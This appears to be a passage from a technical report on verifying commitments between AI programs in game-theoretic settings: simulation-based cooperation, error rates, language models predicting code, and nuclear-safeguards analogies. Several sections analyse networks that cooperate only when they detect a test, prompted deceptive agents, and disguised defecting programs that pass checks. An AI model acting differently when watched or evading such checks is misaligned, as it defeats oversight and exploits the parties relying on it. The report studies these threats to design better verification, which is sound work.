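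In other games, one run may be too few. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a player can keep $3 or send it to a second player, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player then either returns $4 or keeps everything. If the first player's program simulates the second player's once and sends the money when the simulation returns $4, the second player does best by keeping everything one time in four. This earns $2.25 on average, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If the first player's program instead runs two independent simulations and requires both to return $4, the same strategy earns only $1.69. Only the first player needs to simulate in this game, because only the second can cheat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are tempted to cheat, so each program has to respond to the other.

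### When simulations go wrong

So far, each simulation has reproduced the rival's action exactly. In practice, a run might end too early, or a verifier might use a cheaper model to predict what the rival's network would do. The effect of such errors is simple to calculate. Suppose that each simulation misreads cooperation as defection with probability e, and never makes the opposite mistake. If c is the probability that a copy of Grounded FairBot cooperates with another copy, then

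> c = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − e)c, so c = ε / (1 − (1 − ε)(1 − e))

The errors accumulate because a single misreading anywhere in the chain makes every program above it defect. A larger ε shortens the chain, but it also gives more away to DefectBot:

| ε | Average simulations | Cooperation between copies, e = 1% | Cooperation between copies, e = 5% | DefectBot's payoff | Verifier's payoff against DefectBot |
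|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 50% | 17% | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 84% | 51% | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 92% | 69% | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 96% | 83% | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 1.5 | 98.5% | 93% | 1.80 | 0.60 |

Errors also change the rival's best reply. With ε = 0.05 and e = 1%, a copy of Grounded FairBot averages 1.84 against another copy. The rival would average 1.98 by submitting CooperateBot instead, because CooperateBot never defects by mistake. Two copies are therefore no longer in equilibrium. If the rival submits CooperateBot, the verifier gains by switching to DefectBot.

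Two copies of the verifier are in equilibrium only if (1 − ε)(1 − e) is exactly 1/2. If e is 1%, ε must be about 0.495. The two copies then cooperate 99% of the time, and every program the rival could submit earns an average of 1.99. The rival would therefore do just as well by submitting DefectBot, but the verifier would then get only about 0.5.

Repeated games with mistakes involve the same trade-off. Generous tit for tat sometimes forgives a defection at random. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes this as a way to balance generosity against the risk of exploitation. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that forgiveness is essential when players make errors, but that exploiters can profit from it if cooperation isn't valuable enough.

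### More players and shared randomness

Grounded FairBot doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program runs both of the others, new simulations start faster than old ones end. Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2, the probability that the process ever stops is at most ε/(1 − ε), or 11% for ε = 0.1.

Their solution is to give each program a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs all the programs on shortened versions of the list and bases its action on the results. The simulated programs have fewer steps left, so the process ends. Each program can also respond to a whole history of simulated moves, as in a repeated game, not just the last one.

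The payoffs such programs can sustain depend on whether they all receive the same list of random numbers. If they do, they can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by randomizing together, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The programs may have to punish a player for using private random numbers, and everyone has to agree on the source of the shared ones. Oesterheld acknowledged in the AXRP interview that having to coordinate this way is a drawback compared with the original program. However, the simulations still end if the players choose slightly different values of ε.

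Without shared randomness, programs that rely only on simulation cannot sustain some cooperative outcomes. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who each get 10 gold pieces if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but any two pirates can enforce a split of 9 each by both hiring a lawyer. If one pirate defects on three-quarters of its private random draws, the other two detect this in separate simulations with different random numbers, so they often fail to hire lawyers at the same time. The defector then averages at least 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-only programs without shared randomness can make full cooperation an equilibrium in this game.

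The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is easier because a player's payoff is the sum of two separate parts, 1 point for defecting and 2 if the other player cooperates. For games of this type, Cooper and colleagues prove that private randomness is enough. Their programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by randomizing independently, as long as each player averages more than the 1 point from mutual defection. Simulation can therefore support unequal agreements, such as one in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates.

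### Meeting programs that look for proofs

Two developers might choose different methods, with one submitting Grounded FairBot and the other FairBot. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that these programs cooperate with each other. Let A be the statement that Grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot:

1. If A has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates.
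2. If FairBot cooperates, so does Grounded FairBot, either outright or by copying.
3. So if A has a proof, A is true. By Löb's theorem, A therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC searches only for a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's, so step 2 applies to it directly and Löb's theorem isn't needed here.

PrudentBot also requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot. Grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε, so the original PrudentBot defects against it. Oesterheld therefore considers a version that accepts any opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version cooperates with Grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is set to 0.4 to tolerate errors, PrudentBot would have to accept opponents that cooperate with DefectBot 40% of the time.

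Any two of these four programs form a cooperative equilibrium if θ meets this condition and ε is positive but within the incentive limit, which is 2/3 for the payoffs Oesterheld uses. CliqueBot defects against all four.

These results assume that simulations are accurate. If Grounded FairBot sometimes mispredicts its opponent's move, FairBot can't prove that Grounded FairBot will cooperate, so FairBot defects. A version of FairBot that accepts a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.99 could still cooperate when e is 1%, because Grounded FairBot would mispredict its move in fewer than 1% of matches. Grounded FairBot would also have to run FairBot's entire proof search, which may take far too long.

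### Reading the program instead of running it

A verifier can also ask a language model to read the rival's code and predict what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models this way, as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. A prediction doesn't have to start another simulation, so it avoids the endless chain of simulations, but it may be wrong.

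Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how often such predictions are right. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked language models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the answers by running the programs. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was about the same, 88.0%, when they removed comments and replaced the names of the programs. It fell only to 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it didn't depend on helpful labels. Smaller models did much better when told to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, improved from 40.2% to 79.7%.

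If the remaining errors were equally common for cooperative and uncooperative programs, a verifier relying on o4-mini would cooperate with about 12% of defectors. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably more accurate. But the task was easier than checking a commitment. The opponent always cooperated, whereas a verifier's own choice depends on the rival's. The programs' authors weren't trying to deceive anyone, and a hostile programmer could disguise a program much more thoroughly than by renaming variables. The models were also significantly less accurate on programs that make random choices, as Grounded FairBot does.

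In a second experiment, language model agents wrote programs to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could revise them nine times after reading the opponent's previous version. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some simply to maximize their score. The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. This is weak evidence that reading code prevents exploitation, because the programs soon stopped analyzing each other's code and turned into variants of tit for tat. Those strategies respond to the opponent's earlier moves, which don't exist in a one-shot match. In a simulation where successful types became more common, a population of deceptive agents was as stable as one of cooperative agents.

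Earlier tournaments showed how easily a superficial reading of an opponent's code fails. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts that the top three programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Oesterheld recalled in the AXRP interview that many programs in a later tournament searched for particular words in the opponent's code. He thought the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

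### The open-strategy dictator game

In Glass's game, each player submits a short document in ordinary language, rather than code, that describes when it would share. One player, the dictator, either splits an endowment of 60 equally or takes it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and determines which choice the dictator's document implies. Every strategy plays every other in both roles, and also plays itself.

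The value of receiving v is ln(1 + v), so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Over a pair of rounds in which each player is dictator once, each player's payoff is 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, the taker's payoff is 7.55 and the sharer's is 3.43. These payoffs form a mild Prisoner's Dilemma, because exploiting a sharer gains only 0.68 over sharing, while mutual sharing is worth 2.76 more than mutual taking. In the payoff table used here, both differences are 1.

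Glass entered nine strategies. The top three and the two unconditional strategies scored as follows:

| Strategy | Shares with | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperative players, but not those who always share | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with a player that always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.08 |
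| Selfish | No one | 40.43 |

Only the top three strategies were undominated. For each of the other six, another strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Reading a rival accurately didn't always lead to cooperation. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry took from each other because they have different rules for treating players who always share.

Two copies of Mirror create the same circular condition as two FairBots. Each shares only if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent. Logic alone doesn't determine which happens, but Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing. In the match between Mirror and another conditional strategy, where the same kind of choice arose, it reasoned that reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat cooperate with each other. Glass defends this as a reading of what Mirror's author intended, but attributes it to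 the judge rather than the strategy.

Rivals making a commitment have no such judge unless both agree to obey one. If each player uses its own model, both models must resolve the circularity in the same way. Glass had two other models judge the same 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 97.5% of them and Claude Fable 5 on 96.3%, while the two agreed with each other on 93.8%. All the disagreements concerned borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counts as rewarding defectors. This agreement is encouraging, but the nine documents together contain only about 500 words. In one respect, the experiment also assumes away the verifier's main problem, because the judge carries out what each document states and no player can describe one strategy and follow another. Glass notes that outside the game, the other side may be optimizing how it appears when someone investigates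 it.

### Running a neural network

Simulation avoids that gap between description and behavior, but it requires a network that the verifier can run. Oesterheld said in the AXRP interview that players usually won't see an opponent's full source code. A player might know the prompt its rival gives a language model but not have the model's weights, or might have the weights but be unable to do much with them. A neutral host could run both networks and reveal only their actions, so neither developer would have to show its weights to the other. With ε = 0.05, each player's decision would take about 20 runs on average, far fewer than the 2,995 needed for a certificate of "below 0.1%". The host would also need to set a time limit and treat a network that exceeds it as defecting, since a rival could otherwise stall forever.

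The simulated match must also look real to the network inside it. In the programs of Cooper and colleagues, a simulated program can't detect that it is being simulated, because its list of random numbers doesn't show how many steps come after it. A neural network may have other clues that the match is simulated, as it may in any test.

Even a weak clue that it is in a match rather than a simulation can make defection profitable for the rival. Suppose the rival's network defects whenever it sees a certain clue and otherwise cooperates. The rival gains 1 point each time it defects in the match and loses 2 points each time it defects in the verifier's simulation, which the verifier runs with probability 1 − ε. The rival therefore profits if the clue is more than 2(1 − ε) times as common in matches as in simulations. With ε = 0.05, a clue that appears in 10% of matches and 5% of simulations is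 just enough. With ε = 0.4, the clue needs to be only 1.2 times as common. A larger ε therefore protects against misreadings but makes the verifier easier to exploit.

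## What error rates a rival could tolerate

Grounded FairBot deters defection even when ε is 0.4, meaning that it cooperates with 40% of the defectors it meets. A check can therefore be much less reliable than a proof and still give a rival a reason to cooperate. How unreliable it can be depends on whether the verifier only needs to make defection unprofitable or has to survive a rival that defects even at a loss.

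The limits below are this report's own calculations from the payoffs, not published results. In them, a is the false acceptance rate (the share of defectors that pass the check) and b is the false rejection rate (the share of cooperators that fail it). The limits for deterrence don't hold against a rival that can defect undetectably, because its defecting program passes every time.

### Deterring a program that always defects

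Suppose two developers submit programs that check each other. An honest program cooperates if the other program passes its check and defects otherwise. The verifier submits an honest program, and the rival chooses between an honest program and one that always defects.

In the payoff table used here, a player gets 1 point for defecting and 2 points if the other player cooperates. The rival's honest program passes the verifier's check with probability 1 − b, which earns it 2(1 − b) points on average. It also wrongly rejects the verifier's program with probability b and then defects, which adds b points and brings its average to 2 − b. A program that always defects gets 1 point, plus another 2 if it passes the check, which happens with probability a, so it averages 1 + 2a. Honesty is at least as good as defection if a is no more than (1 − b)/2. If b is 10%, the verifier can wrongly accept up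 to 45% of defectors and honesty will still be at least as good for the rival.

For other payoffs, the limit is

> a ≤ (1 − b)(R − P)/(T − P)

This formula holds when T + S = R + P, because each player's payoff then splits into two parts, as it does here. It also holds for any Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players publish the results of both checks before the match and both defect unless both programs passed. If b is zero, the limit equals the limit on ε for Grounded FairBot, because ε is the rate at which that program accepts defectors.

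False rejections make deterrence harder because they reduce the reward for honesty. If b is 50%, a can't exceed 25%. The temptation to defect can matter even more. If lone defection were worth 11 points instead of 3, and lone cooperation −8 so that the condition still held, the limit on a at b = 10% would fall from 45% to 9%.

### Deterring occasional defection

A rival could instead submit a program that defects only some of the time, hoping that it will pass the tests and then defect in the match. Suppose that the program defects with probability d on each run and can't tell tests from the match. The verifier runs n tests, publishes the results and counts a single defection as a failure. After a failure, both players defect. The rival's average payoff is then

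> P + (1 − d)ⁿ [(R − P) + d(T − R)]

The factor (1 − d)ⁿ is the probability of passing every test. The bracketed term is the rival's gain over mutual defection if it passes.

When d is small, raising it slightly has two effects. The rival gains T − R more often in the match, but it also has n more chances to fail a test and lose R − P. Honesty is best if

> n ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

The same condition rules out larger values of d. With the payoff table used here, one test is enough to meet it, but only barely. A program that defects 10% of the time then averages 1.99 instead of 2, so the rival loses almost nothing by trying it. With two tests, the average falls to 1.89.

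If the temptation T − R is 1,000 times the gain from cooperation R − P, the verifier needs 1,000 tests to remove the rival's incentive to defect. With only 100 tests, the rival would do best by defecting about 0.9% of the time. It would then pass 41% of the time, and its average gain over mutual defection would be about four times what it would gain by always cooperating.

Certifying that a rival's program defects less than 0.1% of the time takes 2,995 tests, so 1,000 tests are too few, and a single test certifies almost nothing. Deterrence requires less testing because the verifier only has to make sure that the rival loses more from failed tests than it gains from defecting in the match, which doesn't require finding out how often the program defects.

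### Protecting the verifier

Some rivals may defect whatever the incentives. A developer might misjudge its chances or want to harm the verifier, or its network might have a flaw the developer doesn't know about. Let π be the share of rivals that defect regardless, and suppose the rest are honest.

A verifier that refuses to cooperate with anyone gets P in every match, because honest rivals reject it. If it relies on the check instead, it gains R − P from each honest rival and loses P − S from each defector that passes. Ignoring false rejections for now, the check is worth using if

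> a ≤ (1 − π)(R − P)/(π(P − S))

With this payoff table and π at 10%, the right side is 9, so the limit has no effect. The verifier could accept every rival and average 1.8 points, compared with 1 point from mutual defection. But the other 90% of rivals would then have no reason to stay honest.

The result is very different when being exploited would be a disaster. This table gives the highest acceptable false acceptance rate:

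| Loss from being exploited, as a multiple of the gain from cooperation | π = 1% | π = 10% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| 100 | 99% | 9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.99% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0099% | 0.0009% | 0.0001% |

If the loss from being exploited is 10,000 times the gain and 10% of rivals defect regardless, a can't exceed 0.0009, or 0.09%. That is 500 times stricter than the 45% that was enough for deterrence. The limits differ so much because deterrence depends on the rival's potential gain, while protection depends on the verifier's potential loss. When the players publish their results, S doesn't appear in the deterrence formula. A check that deters every rival that responds to incentives can therefore still leave the verifier exposed to ruin by a rival that defects regardless.

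A verifier could meet the limit of 0.0009 by choosing the match at random from 1,112 programs and using the other 1,111 as tests, provided the rival's network can't distinguish the match from the tests. The estimate of π remains a weak point, because lowering it from 10% to 1% makes the limit 11 times looser and there is little experience with AI commitments to base it on.

### The cost of a strict test

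Strict tests also reject programs built to cooperate. If such a program fails once in 1,000 runs on average, it has only a 37% chance of passing a test that requires 1,000 runs without a failure (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). If both players have to pass this test, they cooperate in about 14% of matches and average 1.14 points each instead of nearly 2.

If the verifier allows up to three failures in 1,000 tests, the same honest network passes 98% of the time, but the guarantee against exploitation becomes four times weaker. A rival's network that defects on four of the 1,001 programs now passes if one of the four is the match, which has a probability of 4 in 1,001. The allowance also gives rivals a reason to defect occasionally, since a rare defection will almost never make them fail. With the payoff table used here, a rival would do best by defecting in only about 0.02% of runs.

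When the stakes are very high, the verifier is right to reject a network that fails once in 1,000 runs. If the loss from being exploited is 10,000 times the gain from cooperation, the verifier would lose ten times that gain in an average match, even if every failure is an accident. Cooperation is worthwhile only with networks that fail less than about once in 10,000 runs, and those would pass all 1,111 tests at least 89% of the time. Strict testing is most wasteful at moderate stakes, where an occasional accident would be tolerable. False rejections also tighten the limit for protection. The verifier gains nothing from the honest rivals it turns away, so the limit has to be multiplied by 1 − b, where b is the share of honest rivals rejected.

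### Many matches under one certificate

A developer might certify a network once and then use it in many matches. If the matches are simultaneous, neither player can react to results from the other matches. Both players' gains and losses grow in proportion to the number of matches, so the three limits stay the same on average. But the risk is more concentrated, because one defector that passes the check can exploit the verifier in 1,000 matches at once. Separate certificates for 1,000 unrelated rivals would spread out the errors.

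If the matches are played one after another, the verifier can withdraw the certificate after the first defection. A program that always defects then gets T only once, while an honest one gets R each time. With m matches, the limits on a for deterrence and for protection both become m times looser. At b = 10%, three matches are enough to make always defecting unprofitable, even for a program that is certain to pass. But a rival that knows which match is last can cooperate until then and defect in that one, as in any Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds.

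A network that defects in 0.1% of matches has a 63% chance of defecting at least once in 1,000 matches. To keep the chance of *any* exploitation at one in 1,112, the number of programs must grow in proportion to the number of matches. For 1,000 matches, the verifier would have to choose the programs at random from among 1,112,000, or repeat the tests as it went along.

### Noisy signals of similarity

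A verifier may find it easier to measure how much a rival's program resembles its own than to predict what that program will do. CliqueBot does this crudely, by checking whether the two programs are identical. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) replaces this test with a single noisy number that indicates how similar they are.

In their simplest example, each player chooses only a threshold, and its program cooperates if the difference it observes between the two programs is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn independently for each program. A player gets G for mutual cooperation, G + 1 for defecting alone, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Setting G = 2 gives the payoffs used here.

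Suppose that the noise is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and that both players choose a threshold of 1. The observed difference never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. If the rival lowers its threshold by a small amount x, two things happen:

- The rival's program cooperates only if x plus the noise is at most 1 − x, so it defects with probability 2x.
- The verifier's program cooperates only if x plus the noise is at most 1, so it defects with probability x.

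The rival gains 2x points from its own defections and loses Gx points from the verifier's, so it gains nothing by lowering the threshold if G is at least 2. In the payoff table used here, G is exactly 2, so the rival would break even. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when G is at least 2, any threshold above 0 and up to the maximum noise gives an equilibrium if both players choose it. If G is above 2, the rival strictly loses by choosing a different threshold.

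The shape of the noise matters in this example, but the amount doesn't, because players can raise their thresholds to match. If the noise has no upper bound, as with a normal distribution, no finite threshold guarantees cooperation, so full cooperation can't be an equilibrium. With normal noise and G = 2, the players cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium, which gives each an average payoff of 1.5.

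The example also makes the verifier's job easier by letting rivals choose only a threshold. A real rival might try to make a defecting program look similar. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who sometimes succeed in faking a difference of zero. The calculation for false acceptance also applies here. With G = 2, a rival whose program always defects does no better than by cooperating if the fake works at most half the time.

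They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way. They built a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are both complicated functions that a network has to learn. The score was −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks received a noisy measure of how far apart their outputs were, and took turns training to do as well as possible against each other.

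Networks that started from random weights generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, slightly more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but soon became less cooperative when they trained against each other.

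This is mildly encouraging, because some cooperation survived even though the second stage rewarded a network for defecting while looking similar. However, a hostile developer could search much harder for such a network. The experiments also needed the first stage to start cooperation, so two developers who only trained their networks to win would probably not get it.

### Bagwell's objection

In many games, a player gains by committing to a move first and letting the other player see it. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in the observation eliminates this advantage.

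Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the claim with a simple game. A leader goes left or right, and a follower then does the same. The leader's payoff, in German marks, comes first:

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader goes left** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader goes right** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If both choose at the same time, going right earns the leader 1.60 more whatever the follower does. The follower does best by matching the leader, so both go right and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader does better by going left, because the follower then goes left too and the leader gets 4.80.

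Now suppose that the follower receives the wrong signal 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will go left, it will treat a signal of "right" as an error and go left anyway. The leader can then go right and get 6.40, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader always goes left. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to go right, as they would if the follower had seen no signal.

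The same reasoning applies to a verifier that can decide after seeing the test results. If the verifier were sure its rival was honest, it would dismiss a failed test as a false alarm, and the rival could then safely submit a defecting program.

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied to Bagwell by showing that, if players can randomize, his game always has another equilibrium, which is close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, the leader goes left 99% of the time in this equilibrium. The follower always goes left after a signal of "left" and goes left 49% of the time after a signal of "right". Because the leader goes right 1% of the time, a signal of "right" is as likely to be true as false, so the follower has a reason to take it seriously. The leader averages 4.78, almost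 as much as with perfect observation. Even with 10% noise, it averages 4.60.

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reaches a similar conclusion for games with several leaders and followers. Except for certain special payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the noiseless game remains approximately achievable when the noise is small.

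Huck and Müller's experiment also supports the reply. With 1% noise, 13 of 20 leaders went left in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a longer session with 10% noise, 3 of 11 leaders went left in the first round and 9 of 11 in the tenth. Followers mostly treated the signal as the leader's actual choice. In the games with noise, they went right after a signal of "left" in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned that followers would respond to the signal, which made commitment worthwhile. The participants were students playing for small sums, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use signals than of how a developer would act with a great deal at stake.

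### Committing to run the check

Bagwell's argument depends on a follower that can ignore the signal. A verifier that has submitted a program can no longer do so. If the program defects after every failed test, it defects even when the failure is almost certainly a false alarm. The rival can't count on leniency, so the limits for deterrence apply, and neither player needs to randomize between programs. Cooperation based on similarity likewise survives noise because the players fix their thresholds before they know what the noise will be.

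In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the verifier needs such a binding rule anyway, because it would otherwise defect whatever the test results.

A binding rule also solves a problem created by the cost of testing. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader's action destroys the value of commitment as completely as if the action were invisible. A follower that already expects a particular action won't pay to look, so the leader can do something else. A verifier that trusted its rival would have the same incentive to skip 1,000 tests and save the money. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that in contests where the follower can pay for a more precise signal, an equilibrium with random choices preserves the full value of commitment. A verifier whose program always runs the tests doesn't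 need this solution, provided the rival knows that the program will run them.

The rival can check what rule the verifier will follow more easily than it can predict what a network will do. The rule "run these tests and defect after any failure" takes only a few lines of ordinary code, which the rival can read and may even be able to prove correct. If the rival has only a noisy view of the code, the limit for deterrence applies to the verifier too. A verifier that secretly submits DefectBot passes the rival's check with probability a and gains nothing on average if a is low enough.

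The problem returns if a developer can overrule its program after seeing the results. A developer that is confident in its rival might rerun a failed test until the rival's network passes. If the rival expects this, the test no longer deters it. So the developers have to give up control of the tests as well as the match, perhaps by handing both to a neutral host.

### Error rates in nuclear safeguards

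States already rely on statistical checks where missing a violation could cause serious harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check whether a state has diverted any from peaceful use. The IAEA says these inspections deter diversion by creating a risk of early detection.

Inspectors can't measure every container precisely, so they take random samples. They aim to detect the loss of a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to build a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives this formula for the number of items to check:

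> n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the smallest number of items that a state would have to tamper with to obtain a significant quantity, and β is the acceptable probability of missing every tampered item. Inspectors commonly aim for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, called low, medium and high. If a plant has 500 cylinders and a state would have to tamper with at least two, inspectors need to check 53, 147 or 342 cylinders, respectively. The actual probability of detection can be lower because measurements may miss a discrepancy.

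For commitments, the low, medium and high levels correspond to false acceptance rates of 80%, 50% and 10%. The glossary gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false alarm rate. With b at 1% and the payoff table used here, the limit for deterrence is 49.5%. The high level meets this limit, the medium level misses it by 0.5 percentage points and the low level misses it by 30.5. The IAEA's 2001 glossary had the same targets for the high and low levels, but put the usual false alarm rate at 5% or less.

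The low level can still deter a state that faces a penalty if caught. Suppose that a player whose defecting program fails the check loses K points in addition to getting P. With no false rejections, the limit becomes

> a ≤ (R − P + K)/(T − P + K)

With K = 3 and the payoff table used here, this is 80%, the same as the miss rate at the low level. A state caught diverting nuclear material can expect consequences beyond losing an agreement. A one-shot match has no such penalty unless the players arrange one, for example by each depositing money with a third party.

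IAEA staff also calculate how likely inspections are to catch a state that plans around them. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the state chooses how many items to tamper with and how much to take from each to minimize the risk of detection. Taking a little from many items makes each discrepancy harder to measure, but makes inspectors more likely to check an item that was tampered with.

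Their example is an invented but realistic enrichment plant with three groups of uranium cylinders. The state does best by taking about 80% of a significant quantity from the enriched uranium and the rest from the depleted uranium. It can get the enriched part by almost emptying one of 500 cylinders, and inspectors measure only 44 of them. They have an 11.2% chance of detecting the diversion anywhere in the plant. A test of neural networks has the same weakness if the verifier calculates the detection rate for a typical defector, because a rival will look for the defector that the tests are least likely to catch.

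States can also try to look honest only during inspections. The glossary lists "borrowing" nuclear material from another facility to replace missing material while inspectors are present. A network that behaves well only in tests is similar. The IAEA can respond by inspecting several facilities at once or arriving at short notice on random dates. A verifier can likewise hide which run is the match, but a network can change its behavior far faster than a state can move uranium.

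None of the IAEA's three levels comes near the 0.09% miss rate a verifier would need if the loss from being exploited were 10,000 times the gain from cooperation and 10% of rivals defected regardless. Several features of safeguards make higher miss rates easier to accept than in a one-shot match, where the damage is immediate and there is no second inspection. Inspections repeat, so if the evidence persists and each inspection has an independent 20% chance of finding it, ten inspections have an 89% chance. A state also needs time to turn diverted material into weapon components, so inspectors may find the diversion before it does any damage. The glossary's estimates of that time range from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA also draws on other information about each state, and can reduce some checks in states where it has found no sign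 of diversion or undeclared activity, much as a verifier could relax its limit for rivals with a low π.
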